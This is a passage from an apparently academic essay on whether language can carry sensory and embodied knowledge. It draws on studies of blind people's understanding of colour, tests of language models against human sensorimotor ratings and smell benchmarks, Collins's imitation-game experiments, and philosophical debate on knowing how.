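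For the sorting tasks, Kim and colleagues calculated how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's figures with the sighted group's. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile and pigs and flamingos in a pink one, but the blind group made no such piles. On each property other than colour, more than 30 per cent of blind participants gave answers that Kim and colleagues could not tell apart from sighted people's, while no blind participant did so on colour.

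The obvious explanation for what blind people know about appearance is that sighted people tell them and they remember it. If so, they should do best on whatever is easiest to put into words. Kim and colleagues measured this by asking sighted participants to label their piles and calculating, for each animal,

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1),

where nᵢ is the number of times people used a particular word and N is the total number of words. D is the chance that two words drawn at random from the labels are the same. If ten people call an elephant grey and ten call it silver, D is (10 × 9 + 10 × 9) / (20 × 19), or about 0.47. That happens to be the average for colour, which was far easier to label than shape or texture.

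| Sorted by | Ease of labelling (D) | Blind–sighted agreement | Match with evolutionary distance, sighted | Match with evolutionary distance, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, the property that sighted people describe most easily. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can infer that they have feathers without being told. This works for shape and texture, because related animals tend to share them, but it fails for colour, since animals as distantly related as polar bears and swans can both be white. The last two columns of the table fit this account, because only the blind group's colour piles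 showed any tendency to put related animals together.

The blind participants' mistakes are also consistent with inferring an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30 per cent said that elephants do, as one would expect if they reasoned that mammals are furry. Asked to pick the odd shape out of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted people chose the parrot, whereas most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. In one case inference was more accurate than sight. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, whereas most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

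This is good evidence that blind people infer a lot, but weaker evidence about how much they remember, because the two groups also differed in ways that have little to do with colour. Blind participants rated the animals as less familiar overall, and they agreed less with sighted people about what the animals *eat*. Perhaps the blind participants had less exposure of any sort to animals, including through picture books and wildlife films.

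### Whether people mention the colours at all

The argument from labelling also assumes that people talk about what they find easy to describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, checked this against 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one. "White elephant", for instance, was more common than "grey elephant". Only a quarter of all the colours speakers gave these animals were typical. People avoid saying what everyone already knows. A blind person who learned entirely from descriptions would therefore hear conflicting descriptions and give inconsistent answers, which is roughly what Kim and colleagues found.

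In *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny argue that the muddled colour associations in the subtitles don't match what blind people think either. When blind participants labelled their piles, they still named typical colours more often than untypical ones. Much of the misleading talk comes from names like the Red Lion Hotel and the Pink Panther, which listeners can discount. Someone who hears "this crow is white" can also infer that crows normally aren't.

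That seems right, and it means that a listener who understands why people mention things can learn about the rule even from talk about exceptions. Subtitles are also a poor place to look for plain statements of colour, because film characters rarely need to describe what the audience can see. Encyclopaedias and books for small children are more likely to include the sentence "elephants are grey".

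Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, made a different objection in the same year. They used simple programs that learn a vector for each word by predicting the words around it and have no machinery for explicit reasoning. They measured, for example, whether the vector for "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The distances between animal words partly matched human judgements about shape, texture and, more weakly, colour. The vectors also reflected which animals are related to which. This matters because a blind person has to learn that an ostrich is a bird before she can infer anything from that fact, and she presumably learns it from language. Ostarek and colleagues raised the same point and accused Kim and colleagues of circular reasoning.

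The charge of circularity is unfair. In *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny accept that language is probably a key source of what blind people know about appearance, but they ask how people learn from it. They note that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the program, which made errors no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. They doubt that anyone learns that lions are furry by tracking how often "lion" appears in the same contexts as "fur".

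Some evidence suggests that blind people rely more than sighted people on patterns among words. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, reanalysed an experiment in which 21 early-blind and 21 sighted Italian speakers heard sounds and judged whether each was a real word. Both groups were faster with words that have many close neighbours in meaning, and this effect was stronger in the blind group. But the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance, and recognising a word is very different from knowing what its referent looks like.

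Both sides agree that language carries the information, whether as stated facts or as material for inference. That matters more for the second-hand embodiment argument than which side is right about people. Results from later models have also largely settled that text contains the colours of animals, since a version of GPT-4 trained only on text could say that aardvarks are brown and axolotls pink. If a blind person is unsure what colour flamingos are, it is probably because one person hears and reads only a tiny fraction of what people have written.

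### Why polar bears might be black

If blind people are good at inference, they should do better on questions about colour that they can reason about. Kim, Bedny and two colleagues tested this in a 2021 study, described in Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*. They asked blind and sighted adults what colour various objects usually are, why they are that colour, and how likely two objects of the same kind, picked at random, are to be the same colour.

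Blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But they knew, as sighted participants did, that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Their explanations were as good as sighted people's even when they had the colour wrong. For example, all the sighted participants said that polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind participants said that they are black to absorb heat and keep warm.

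The answer about polar bears is false, but it is reasoned from true beliefs about dark surfaces, sunlight and what an Arctic animal needs. A blind person can have all of these beliefs without knowing the bear's colour, an arbitrary fact that a sighted child learns from a picture. Bedny concludes that talk conveys understanding better than it conveys isolated facts, which is almost the opposite of what Locke expected from testimony.

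To rule out memorised answers, the researchers asked participants to imagine exploring a remote island with its own wildlife, tools and customs. The researchers described invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb, and asked how likely it was that another one would be the same colour. Blind and sighted participants gave matching judgements. For real objects, the match was slightly less exact because blind participants were a little less sure than sighted ones that two natural things of the same kind would share a colour.

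Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours various manufactured objects have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting on the other. Both groups guessed more colours for the objects that benefit from them. Their guesses correlated strongly with separate ratings of how useful the colours would be (0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people).

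Blind people had apparently asked themselves what the maker was trying to do. Sighted people may have done this too, but they could also remember particular books and sweets. This would explain why two groups of sighted people agreed very closely on the exact difference within each pair (0.86), while blind and sighted people agreed less (0.51).

### Gestures and ratings

Almost all these studies used words to test what people had learned from words. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) used gesture instead in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*. They gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to convey each of 60 words over a video call without speaking. Some words named things people handle, such as a spoon, and others named large objects, such as a bridge, or animals.

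Blind participants gestured as often as sighted ones for things people handle, where it is natural to mime using the object. They were less likely to gesture at all for animals or large objects. Sighted people tend to trace the outline of a large object in the air and to act out an animal with their own bodies, and blind people did both less. When the participants then listed features of the same things in words, the two groups' answers had a great deal in common but differed in the details, particularly for animals. So the gap was clearest when people had to show a shape they had never been able to feel, and a list of facts does little to help with that.

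Speed and colleagues asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate how strongly people experience 100 things through each of six senses, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating for vision was 4.09 among blind participants and 4.36 among sighted ones, a difference that was not significant. Blind participants gave touch higher ratings than sighted participants did, 3.35 against 2.74.

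Speed and colleagues asked how far *people* experience each thing by seeing it, because they assumed that blind participants would answer zero for everything if asked about themselves. The ratings for vision therefore show only that blind people know how much sighted people rely on sight. The higher ratings for touch may be more informative, since they suggest that blind people's own experience affects even their judgements about people in general.

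Early-blind people also make some associations that seem to depend on sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that they judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

### Other senses and other people

Premise 2 of the second-hand embodiment argument is that people's words carry the content of their experience. If "content" means facts, people born blind are about the best evidence for it. They have learned from other people what colours objects tend to have and why, and they can apply this to objects that nobody has described to them. Never having seen colour made almost no difference to this kind of reasoning, but it did affect their knowledge of particular facts that they could not infer, and whether colour occurred to them as a reason for grouping two fruits together.

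If "content" means how colours look, these studies don't support the defender. A blind person could answer every question in them correctly and still not know how colours look. Knut Nordby, similarly, had a thorough theory of colour but no idea what his teacher's red vowels looked like to the other children.

Blind people's success in learning facts about appearance may not carry over to language models, because blind people learn from words with the help of everything else they have experienced. Locke thought that a blind person who had felt shapes could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues admit that this experience of shape could explain some of their results. A blind listener who is told that a thing is round already knows roundness by touch. The 2021 study shows that touch can't be the whole explanation, since blind people also did well on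 questions about colour, which nobody can feel. But their other senses may help there too. Blind people associate red with heat and blue with cold, and they have felt heat and cold. They also know what resemblance is from sounds and textures, so when they hear that orange resembles red, they at least know which relation is meant, as the reader with the unlabelled colour diagram did. A blind child who can hear a bird that she can't touch has an example of something that only one sense detects, which may help her understand what eyes are for.

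A text-trained model has no such examples. Kelli could also ask about her own dog while she was stroking it, but nobody talked to the model while it was learning from text. Bedny suspects that blind people learn about colour through casual conversation as well as reading. This learning seems to take time. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared 36 blind toddlers with 72 sighted toddlers who had vocabularies of the same size, and found that the blind toddlers used fewer highly visual words such as "blue" and "see".

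Language models are trained on far more text than any person could read. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that a model may therefore be able to recall what blind people have to work out, so the same answer need not come from the same kind of understanding. They gave their task to the text-only GPT-4, and its guesses resembled people's, but less closely than blind and sighted people's guesses resembled each other. They also asked the participants and GPT-4 to explain their guesses. A sighted participant said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 had never seen an instruction manual, though many of the people who wrote its training text had. It explained its guess about manuals by writing, "Most I've seen usually have a base color".

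## Text-trained models tested on sight, touch and movement

GPT-4 estimated fairly well how colourful manufactured objects are. Researchers have also tested language models on the other senses and on what people do with their hands, feet and mouths. Most of these experiments compare a model's answers with human ratings of words.

### Comparing two sets of ratings

A typical question is how much people experience "rose" by smelling, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). Suppose a group of people and a model each rate three words for smell and taste, with these invented results:

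| Word | People: smell | People: taste | Model: smell | Model: taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| noodles | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| rose | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

A researcher can compare the model's ratings with people's one scale at a time, or compare the whole pattern at once. For the whole pattern, she treats each word's two ratings as a position on a graph and measures the distance between every pair of words. In the people's ratings, pasta is 1 unit from noodles and 5.4 from rose, and noodles is 5.8 from rose. The model's distances for the same pairs are 1, 3.2 and 2.2. She then ranks the pairs by distance in each set and correlates the two rankings. Pasta and noodles are the closest pair in both sets, but the furthest pair is different, so the correlation is only 0.5.

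Real studies use up to 11 scales and thousands of words. Researchers can also apply the method without asking the model anything, by measuring the distances between its internal vectors for the words.

Early work mostly tested colour. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the vectors for colour words in text-trained models partly reproduce the distances between colours as people see them. A year later, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some numerical colour codes with their names, and its largest version could then name some colours outside the examples. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked later GPT models to judge how similar various stimuli are, and the answers correlated with people's for colour, pitch, loudness, consonants, taste and the timbre of instruments. These studies didn't cover movement and used only a narrow range of words.

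### Four models and 4,442 words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested language models on words ranging from "flower" to "justice". The human ratings came from two collections that share about 4,442 words. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people had rated words on scales such as how pleasant, how exciting and how easy to imagine they are. The researchers used seven of these scales and called them non-sensorimotor because none directly concerns a sense or a movement. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience each word through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, which people use to notice hunger or a racing heart.

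The models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, GPT-4 and Gemini on images as well. When Xu and colleagues used the original Lancaster instructions, the model kept replying that it had no body and could not experience anything, so they asked how much *human beings* experience each word. This question tests knowledge of people in general, and someone can answer it well without having the sense in question, as Speed and colleagues' blind participants did for vision.

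GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness and 0.91 for ease of imagining, but at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. The second column of the table counts the cases, one for each model on each scale, in which they found no evidence of lower agreement. The last two columns show how well the whole pattern of distances matched, averaged over each company's two models.

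| Scales | As close to people as people are to each other | Pattern match, GPT models | Pattern match, Google models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 16 of 28 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 of 24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Motor (5) | 2 of 20 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Xu and colleagues describe a decline in model performance from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features. The counts support this, but the pattern matches support it less clearly. The GPT models did almost as well on the senses as on the non-sensorimotor scales, but much worse on movement. The Google models did equally badly on the senses and on movement.

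All six successes on the sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4. For sight, touch and hand movements, its ratings matched individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings matched each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each person's ratings contain a lot of personal quirks, so a model that always gave the typical answer would score higher than most people on this measure.

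Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement was hardest. People may seldom write about it, since someone who writes that she opened a jar does not usually describe her grip. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on moving than knowledge of colour depends on seeing. Better text could fix the first problem, but no amount of text would fix the second. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. They do show that quantity of text alone is not enough, since GPT-3 had already processed about as much as a person could read in 20,000 years.

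### Adding pictures

GPT-4 matched people's ratings better than GPT-3.5 did, and Xu and colleagues asked whether its training on images was the reason. If so, GPT-4 should have improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. In people's ratings, ease of imagining correlates strongly with sight (0.69), while taste hardly does. A scale's correlation with sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

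But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, including its size. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later model that also handles sound and video. GPT-4o's ratings of 3,611 words from the Lancaster Norms were further from people's overall. Its correlation with people's ratings for sight was 0.44, against 0.69 for GPT-4, and it did no better than GPT-4 on hearing. OpenAI has not published the details of either model, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of richer input, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such input makes a model's ratings more like people's.

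*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison between text-only and image-trained models. It tests models on 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, all posed in words. The models include four pairs in which developers had built an image-trained model directly on top of a text-only one. Training on images raised scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The text-only Qwen-Max scored highest on the visual questions, at 61 per cent.

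Seven graduate students answered the same questions. They scored 85 per cent on the visual ones, far ahead of every model. But on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, they scored 88 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92. The model's higher score is a poor reason to think it knew more about touch than the students did. One question asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin, and a model can get this right because plenty of people have written that pineapples are rough.

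The hardest visual questions were different. Yang and colleagues asked, for example, which way the opening of the bottom half faces if you cut the number 3 in half horizontally. The answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "up". Hardly anyone has written the answer down, so the model has to work it out from the shape. But a blind person who had traced a 3 with a finger could do the same, so the mistake does not show that a model needs the experience of seeing. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models reason about shapes.

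*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) reports that comparisons with human brain activity are also mixed, with some favouring image-trained models and others text-only ones. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) compared how models represent the attributes of objects and found that the representations in strong models were largely similar, whether the models had learned from images, text or both. This may help explain why training on pictures makes so little difference. If text already contains most of what people can say about how things look, pictures add little to a model's score on a test that people write and score in words.

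### Reading the senses off word vectors

Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, used ready-made word vectors learned from Chinese web pages and news, a much simpler tool than a language model. They had 291 people rate 3,000 Mandarin words on the 11 Lancaster scales, then predicted each word's ratings from weighted sums of the numbers in its vector. For each scale, they chose the weights that best matched the human ratings for nine-tenths of the words and used them to predict the ratings of the rest, repeating this until every word had a prediction. For example, people rated "breakfast" 3.6 for sight and 4.5 for taste, and the predictions were 3.3 and 3.0.

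The correlation between predicted and human ratings averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.78 for sight to 0.39 for taste. Taste was lowest partly because people gave over 80 per cent of the words a taste rating below 1, so the ratings for most words differed little. Chen and colleagues' human ratings also had an average correlation of 0.62 with those from an earlier Chinese study. That study covered only nouns, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the word vectors predicted the ratings about as well as another group of people would have.

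The Chinese study bears on Xu and colleagues' question about movement. Even simple vectors, which did worst on taste at 0.39, predicted every kind of bodily movement better than that. Text therefore seems to contain a fair amount of information about movement, which the 2023 models may have failed to use when asked.

*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. Wu and colleagues started with GPT-4o-mini, whose pattern of ratings matched people's at only 0.19. Its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although it had learned from images. (Lee and colleagues had got 0.33 from the same model, so the result depends heavily on the procedure.) After Wu and colleagues trained the model further on human ratings of about 2,400 English words, the match rose to 0.72 on a separate set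 of words. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its answers in English. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they raised the match for movement from 0.11 to 0.35.

Ratings of Dutch words for smell and touch contain no direct information about which English words involve the feet. The most likely explanation is that the model already had much of the relevant information from its original training, and that the ratings taught it how people use the scale. It learned something quite specific to the task, though. When Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the senses instead, its ratings hardly improved. A person who regained her sense of smell would presumably get better at both rating words and answering questions about the senses.

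Wu and colleagues call the result a more "embodied" representation, which is misleading, because GPT-4o-mini only learned to give numbers similar to those it received from people with bodies. Chen and colleagues' method also needed thousands of human ratings to find which combination of numbers in the vectors goes with taste. The pattern among the words was not enough to identify it, as we would expect from Newman's objection.

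A model's sensory ratings can agree with people's judgments even for made-up words. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) compares predicted ratings for such words with how often people chose them for each sense. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing and 0.56 for sight, but only 0.18 for smell. Made-up words refer to nothing, so both the people and the model must have relied on the words' spelling or sound.

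### What models bring up unprompted

A rating scale tells the model which sense to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested models without this cue. It covered 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the best available in the first half of 2026. Each model was given 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind. For "art", someone might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis and colleagues used another model to sort the answers into four kinds: sensory or bodily, emotional, social, and mere verbal association. For each noun, they compared the models' mix of answers with people's.

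The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. The models gave far more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings much less. They mentioned bodily and sensory things about as often as people did, but for different words. A second experiment with other abstract words gave similar results. When Chlapanis and colleagues had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including ones for the senses, movement and emotion, the best correlation was 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on the rating task but not on the listing task.

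The models have learned a good deal about which words go with which kinds of experience, but this has surprisingly little influence on what they produce. Most of Connolly's blind participants similarly knew the colours of fruit but didn't sort fruit by colour. A sighted person thinks of a lemon's colour whether or not it is relevant, while someone who knows the colour only as a fact may need a reason to think of it.

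Models may leave out feelings partly because of fine-tuning, so the omission alone doesn't show that they have none. *The Zero Body Problem* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) compared short stories by people and by 19 models, using the Lancaster ratings to measure their sensory language. Every model differed from people on at least ten of 12 measures, though most of the differences were small. Most of the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less sensory language than people on most measures, while the Gemini models used more. One Gemini story opens with a chipped mug warming the narrator's hands.

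Hicke and colleagues also examined a widely used collection of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. The rejected answers contained more language about sight, touch and hand movements, so models trained on such preferences may learn to avoid it. The evidence is only suggestive, but it means that a model may write little about the senses because of what people rewarded. A fluent description of a warm mug is also poor evidence that the model has felt one.

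Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small Gemma models. They found features whose activity tracked human ratings on most scales, usually with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. This held even for the sensory scales, on which the models' own ratings were poor. When they boosted a sensory feature in the smaller model, the model listed slightly more sensory properties. Here too the model contained information about the senses that it did not normally use in its answers.

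### Smell

English speakers describe smells less consistently than colours, so smell should be a hard test for a model that learns from text. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,010 questions about smell. Some ask whether a molecule has a smell, and others ask which of two molecules smells more pleasant or which food gives off a given set of molecules. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 64.4 per cent. It answered about 80 per cent of the food questions correctly, though there were only 30 of them.

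Makri and colleagues asked each question in two ways, once with the ordinary names of the molecules and once in a notation that spells out their atoms and bonds. Small differences in structure can change a molecule's smell. Carvone, for example, has two mirror-image forms, one smelling of spearmint and the other of caraway. All the models scored higher with the names, by about 7 percentage points on average. Makri and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on what people have written about a named substance. The gap was much narrower for the strongest models, which kept over 90 per cent of their score when given only the structure.

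The models did worst at judging whether two mixtures smell alike. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right one of four labels 26 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing, and no model did better than 35 per cent. The models tended to call mixtures similar when they shared many molecules, but mixtures with no molecules in common can smell nearly the same. A person could smell both mixtures, but someone given only the two lists of molecules would probably do badly too. The models' disadvantage therefore seems to come from being unable to smell the samples, rather than from having no past experience of smell.

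A machine can predict how people will describe a smell without having a sense of smell. Makri and colleagues mention an earlier system, the Principal Odor Map, that predicts a molecule's smell from its structure and describes smells about as well as people do. The language models' weakness here may have more to do with chemistry than with never having smelled anything.

### What a test in words can reach

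In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott explains a limit shared by all the experiments so far. A researcher can test a text-only model only by giving it words and examining the words, or the probabilities of words, that it returns. Both the question and the right answer must therefore be expressible in words, so a model could in principle learn from text to give that answer. In the extreme case, it could look the answer up in an enormous table of questions and answers, as in a thought experiment by Ned Block. Its behaviour would then look just like that of a system that had reached the answer in a human way.

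Trott sees some use in such tests. He used to expect that a reader needed physical experience to work out what "it" refers to in "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." Text-trained models can often do this, so the task evidently does not require the experience, even if people draw on theirs. The same reasoning applies to ratings of how much people experience "rose" by smelling. If a model gives the right rating, it is possible to know the rating without smelling roses, but an error shows only that this model had not learned it.

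A harder test would need a task that people can do only by mentally re-creating a sight or a movement. Some psychologists think that understanding "Sam kicked the ball" involves some of the same brain circuits as kicking. If this overlap were essential to understanding, a text-trained model should fail at something that depends on it. Trott says the challenge is to find such a task, and he doubts that one could be posed and answered entirely in words.

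Languages also differ in what their words can express. Trott notes that the Jahai, who are hunter-gatherers, name smells as consistently as they name colours. A model trained on plenty of Jahai text might therefore know more about smell than one trained on English. Makri and colleagues found that pooling a model's answers across 21 languages improved its descriptions of smells. However, some of the improvement may have come from combining many answers, which cancels out random mistakes, and the languages did not include Jahai.

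Even a good vocabulary conveys some parts of an experience better than others. Trott describes a questionnaire that doctors use to ask patients about pain. It groups "throbbing" with words such as "pulsing" and "beating". These words show that the pain comes and goes in a rhythm, but they convey much less of what the hurting feels like. A model can learn about the rhythm from text, and anyone who has heard a drum knows what a rhythm is.

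Faces are a more ordinary example. Most people see them every day, yet Trott says he has never read a description of a face that really fits, unless it said the person looks exactly like someone he already knew. That description works very well, but only for a reader who has seen the other face.

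## Colour-blind people who pass as colour-sighted

Trott's point about tests in words applies to people as well as models. If a colour-blind man talks about colour exactly as other people do, nobody can find out what he lacks by asking him questions. The British sociologist Harry Collins based an experiment on this possibility. He was studying what he calls *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do without being able to practise it. People acquire it by spending a long time with practitioners. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) say that it gives people enough understanding to make sound technical judgements, which is how some managers and sports coaches can do their jobs.

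Collins thinks this is possible because speaking a language is itself a skill, most of which nobody spells out. The boldest version of his idea, the "strong interactional hypothesis", is that someone with as much interactional expertise as possible would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that involves language alone (Collins and Evans, 2015, *Expertise Revisited I*). For example, Collins (2016) claims in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that after enough conversation with tennis players, a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could in principle understand tennis as well as someone who had played all their life.

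### The imitation game

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and his colleagues adapted the game on which Alan Turing modelled his test for machines. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) describe the usual design in *The Modified Imitation Game*. Three people, one of them the judge, sit apart and exchange text messages. For example, the judge and one player might have normal colour vision, while the other player is colour-blind and pretends not to be. The player with normal colour vision answers honestly. The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight, then says who is pretending, how sure she is and why.

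Collins expected colour-blind people to do well because they have spent their whole lives among people who see colours and talk about them. He expected people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it alone, to do badly. Perfect pitch is rare, so most people have hardly ever discussed it with anyone who has it and don't know what such a person would say about, for example, a familiar song in the wrong key. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, report that both predictions held. Judges could not tell people who were well socialised in a group's language from the group's real members, but they could pick out people who were not well socialised in it.

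The group later ran the game with people who had been blind from an early age. Collins and Evans say they did not really believe the strong hypothesis and were looking for where it failed. Blind people passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, whereas sighted people passed as blind only 13 per cent of the time.

This difference is good evidence that the company people keep matters. A sighted person can shut her eyes and learn a little about blindness, but a blind person cannot try out sight. If success in the game depended on first-hand experience, sighted people should have had the advantage.

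The percentages are less reliable than they look, because some participants played several roles but the analysis treated their results as independent. Arsal and colleagues designed a version that avoids this problem. Eight blind and eight sighted people described what goes through their minds when they cross a street, once as themselves and once posing as a member of the other group. Separate judges then read the transcripts one at a time. This version also produced evidence that people acquire such expertise by immersion.

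It is harder to show that colour-blind people acquire their understanding of colour from language alone. Most confuse some reds and greens but see other colours well, so they have far more experience of colour to draw on than Knut Nordby had. Collins and Evans acknowledge the difficulty. Confirming the strong hypothesis requires showing that the people who passed got their understanding purely from talk, and such people are rare.

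Even Nordby might well have passed. The game would have shown that he could talk about colours, and he never denied that.

### Seven questions about gravitational waves

Collins was also a subject of his own experiment. For decades he had followed the physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, and from the mid-1990s he went to most of their conferences. By the end of the 1990s he found he could talk physics with them, although he had never built any apparatus or done the calculations.

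A transcript from 2000 shows what this involved. Collins was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. A disaffected LIGO scientist had persuaded Collins that the team needed to do more research on a 40-metre prototype first. Barish answered that the prototype had already got unwanted noise down to the required level, and that the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of building up the laser light that the full-sized detectors would need. It had not, so Collins asked whether some noise might appear only in that configuration. "Of course," said Barish, though he thought routine engineering could deal with it.

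Collins invites readers to work out his next move before they read it. He suspects most will fail, because a clear explanation of physics makes people feel they understand it better than they do.

In the formal test, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

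The rules helped him, however. The questioner could not ask anything mathematical or personal, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. Collins and Evans defended the ban on mathematics by saying that physicists do not calculate in meetings or when they review grant proposals, and that many hardly need mathematics at all. The Physics World reviewer of their book (*Spot the physicist*) found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. Calculations can be set and answered in writing, so a sociologist who passes only when they are banned has not matched a physicist in *every* test involving language. Collins later tried to use his physics to work out some principles of data analysis for himself. He ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and now calls the attempt futile.

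### Riding a bicycle from a perfect manual

Many critics of the second-hand embodiment argument would say that Collins's experiments prove their point. In their view, conversation only gave him more to say, just as text does for a model, and neither provides know-how.

In the 1940s, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the classic case for separating knowing how from knowing that. He argued that acting intelligently can't be a matter of consulting a rule in one's head and then applying it, because people can also consult a rule well or badly. If doing it well meant consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that know-how is not knowledge of truths, and that people show it by what they are able to do.

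In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is knowledge of truths after all. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way *w* of riding such that she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle. People use such knowledge all the time without consulting it first, so Ryle's regress never starts. The obvious objection is that a friend could point at a passing cyclist and tell Hannah, truly, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle", and she would believe it and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson reply that she must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", much as the forgetful John had to think "I am in Amsterdam", and not just "John is in Amsterdam".

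They also deny that know-how requires ability. A pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play, and a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt she cannot perform. If they are right, critics can't conclude that a language model lacks know-how simply because it has no arms. But the pianist once had arms, and the instructor has skied. Also, on their account, Hannah knows that *w* is a way for *her* to ride. There is no way for a model to ride, though it may know how human beings do.

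If know-how is knowledge of a fact, it might seem that testimony could pass it on. Ted Poston uses this idea against Stanley and Williamson in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?* (2016). People can easily tell each other facts, and just as easily where the station is or when the shop opens, but not how to ride a bicycle, so Poston concludes that know-how is a different kind of knowledge. Katherine Hawley had earlier asked, in *Testimony and Knowing How* (2010), whether there is any useful notion of know-how gained by testimony. She pointed out that people learn a lot from others without simply accepting what they are told as true, as when a beginner follows a coach's instructions and finds out by trying.

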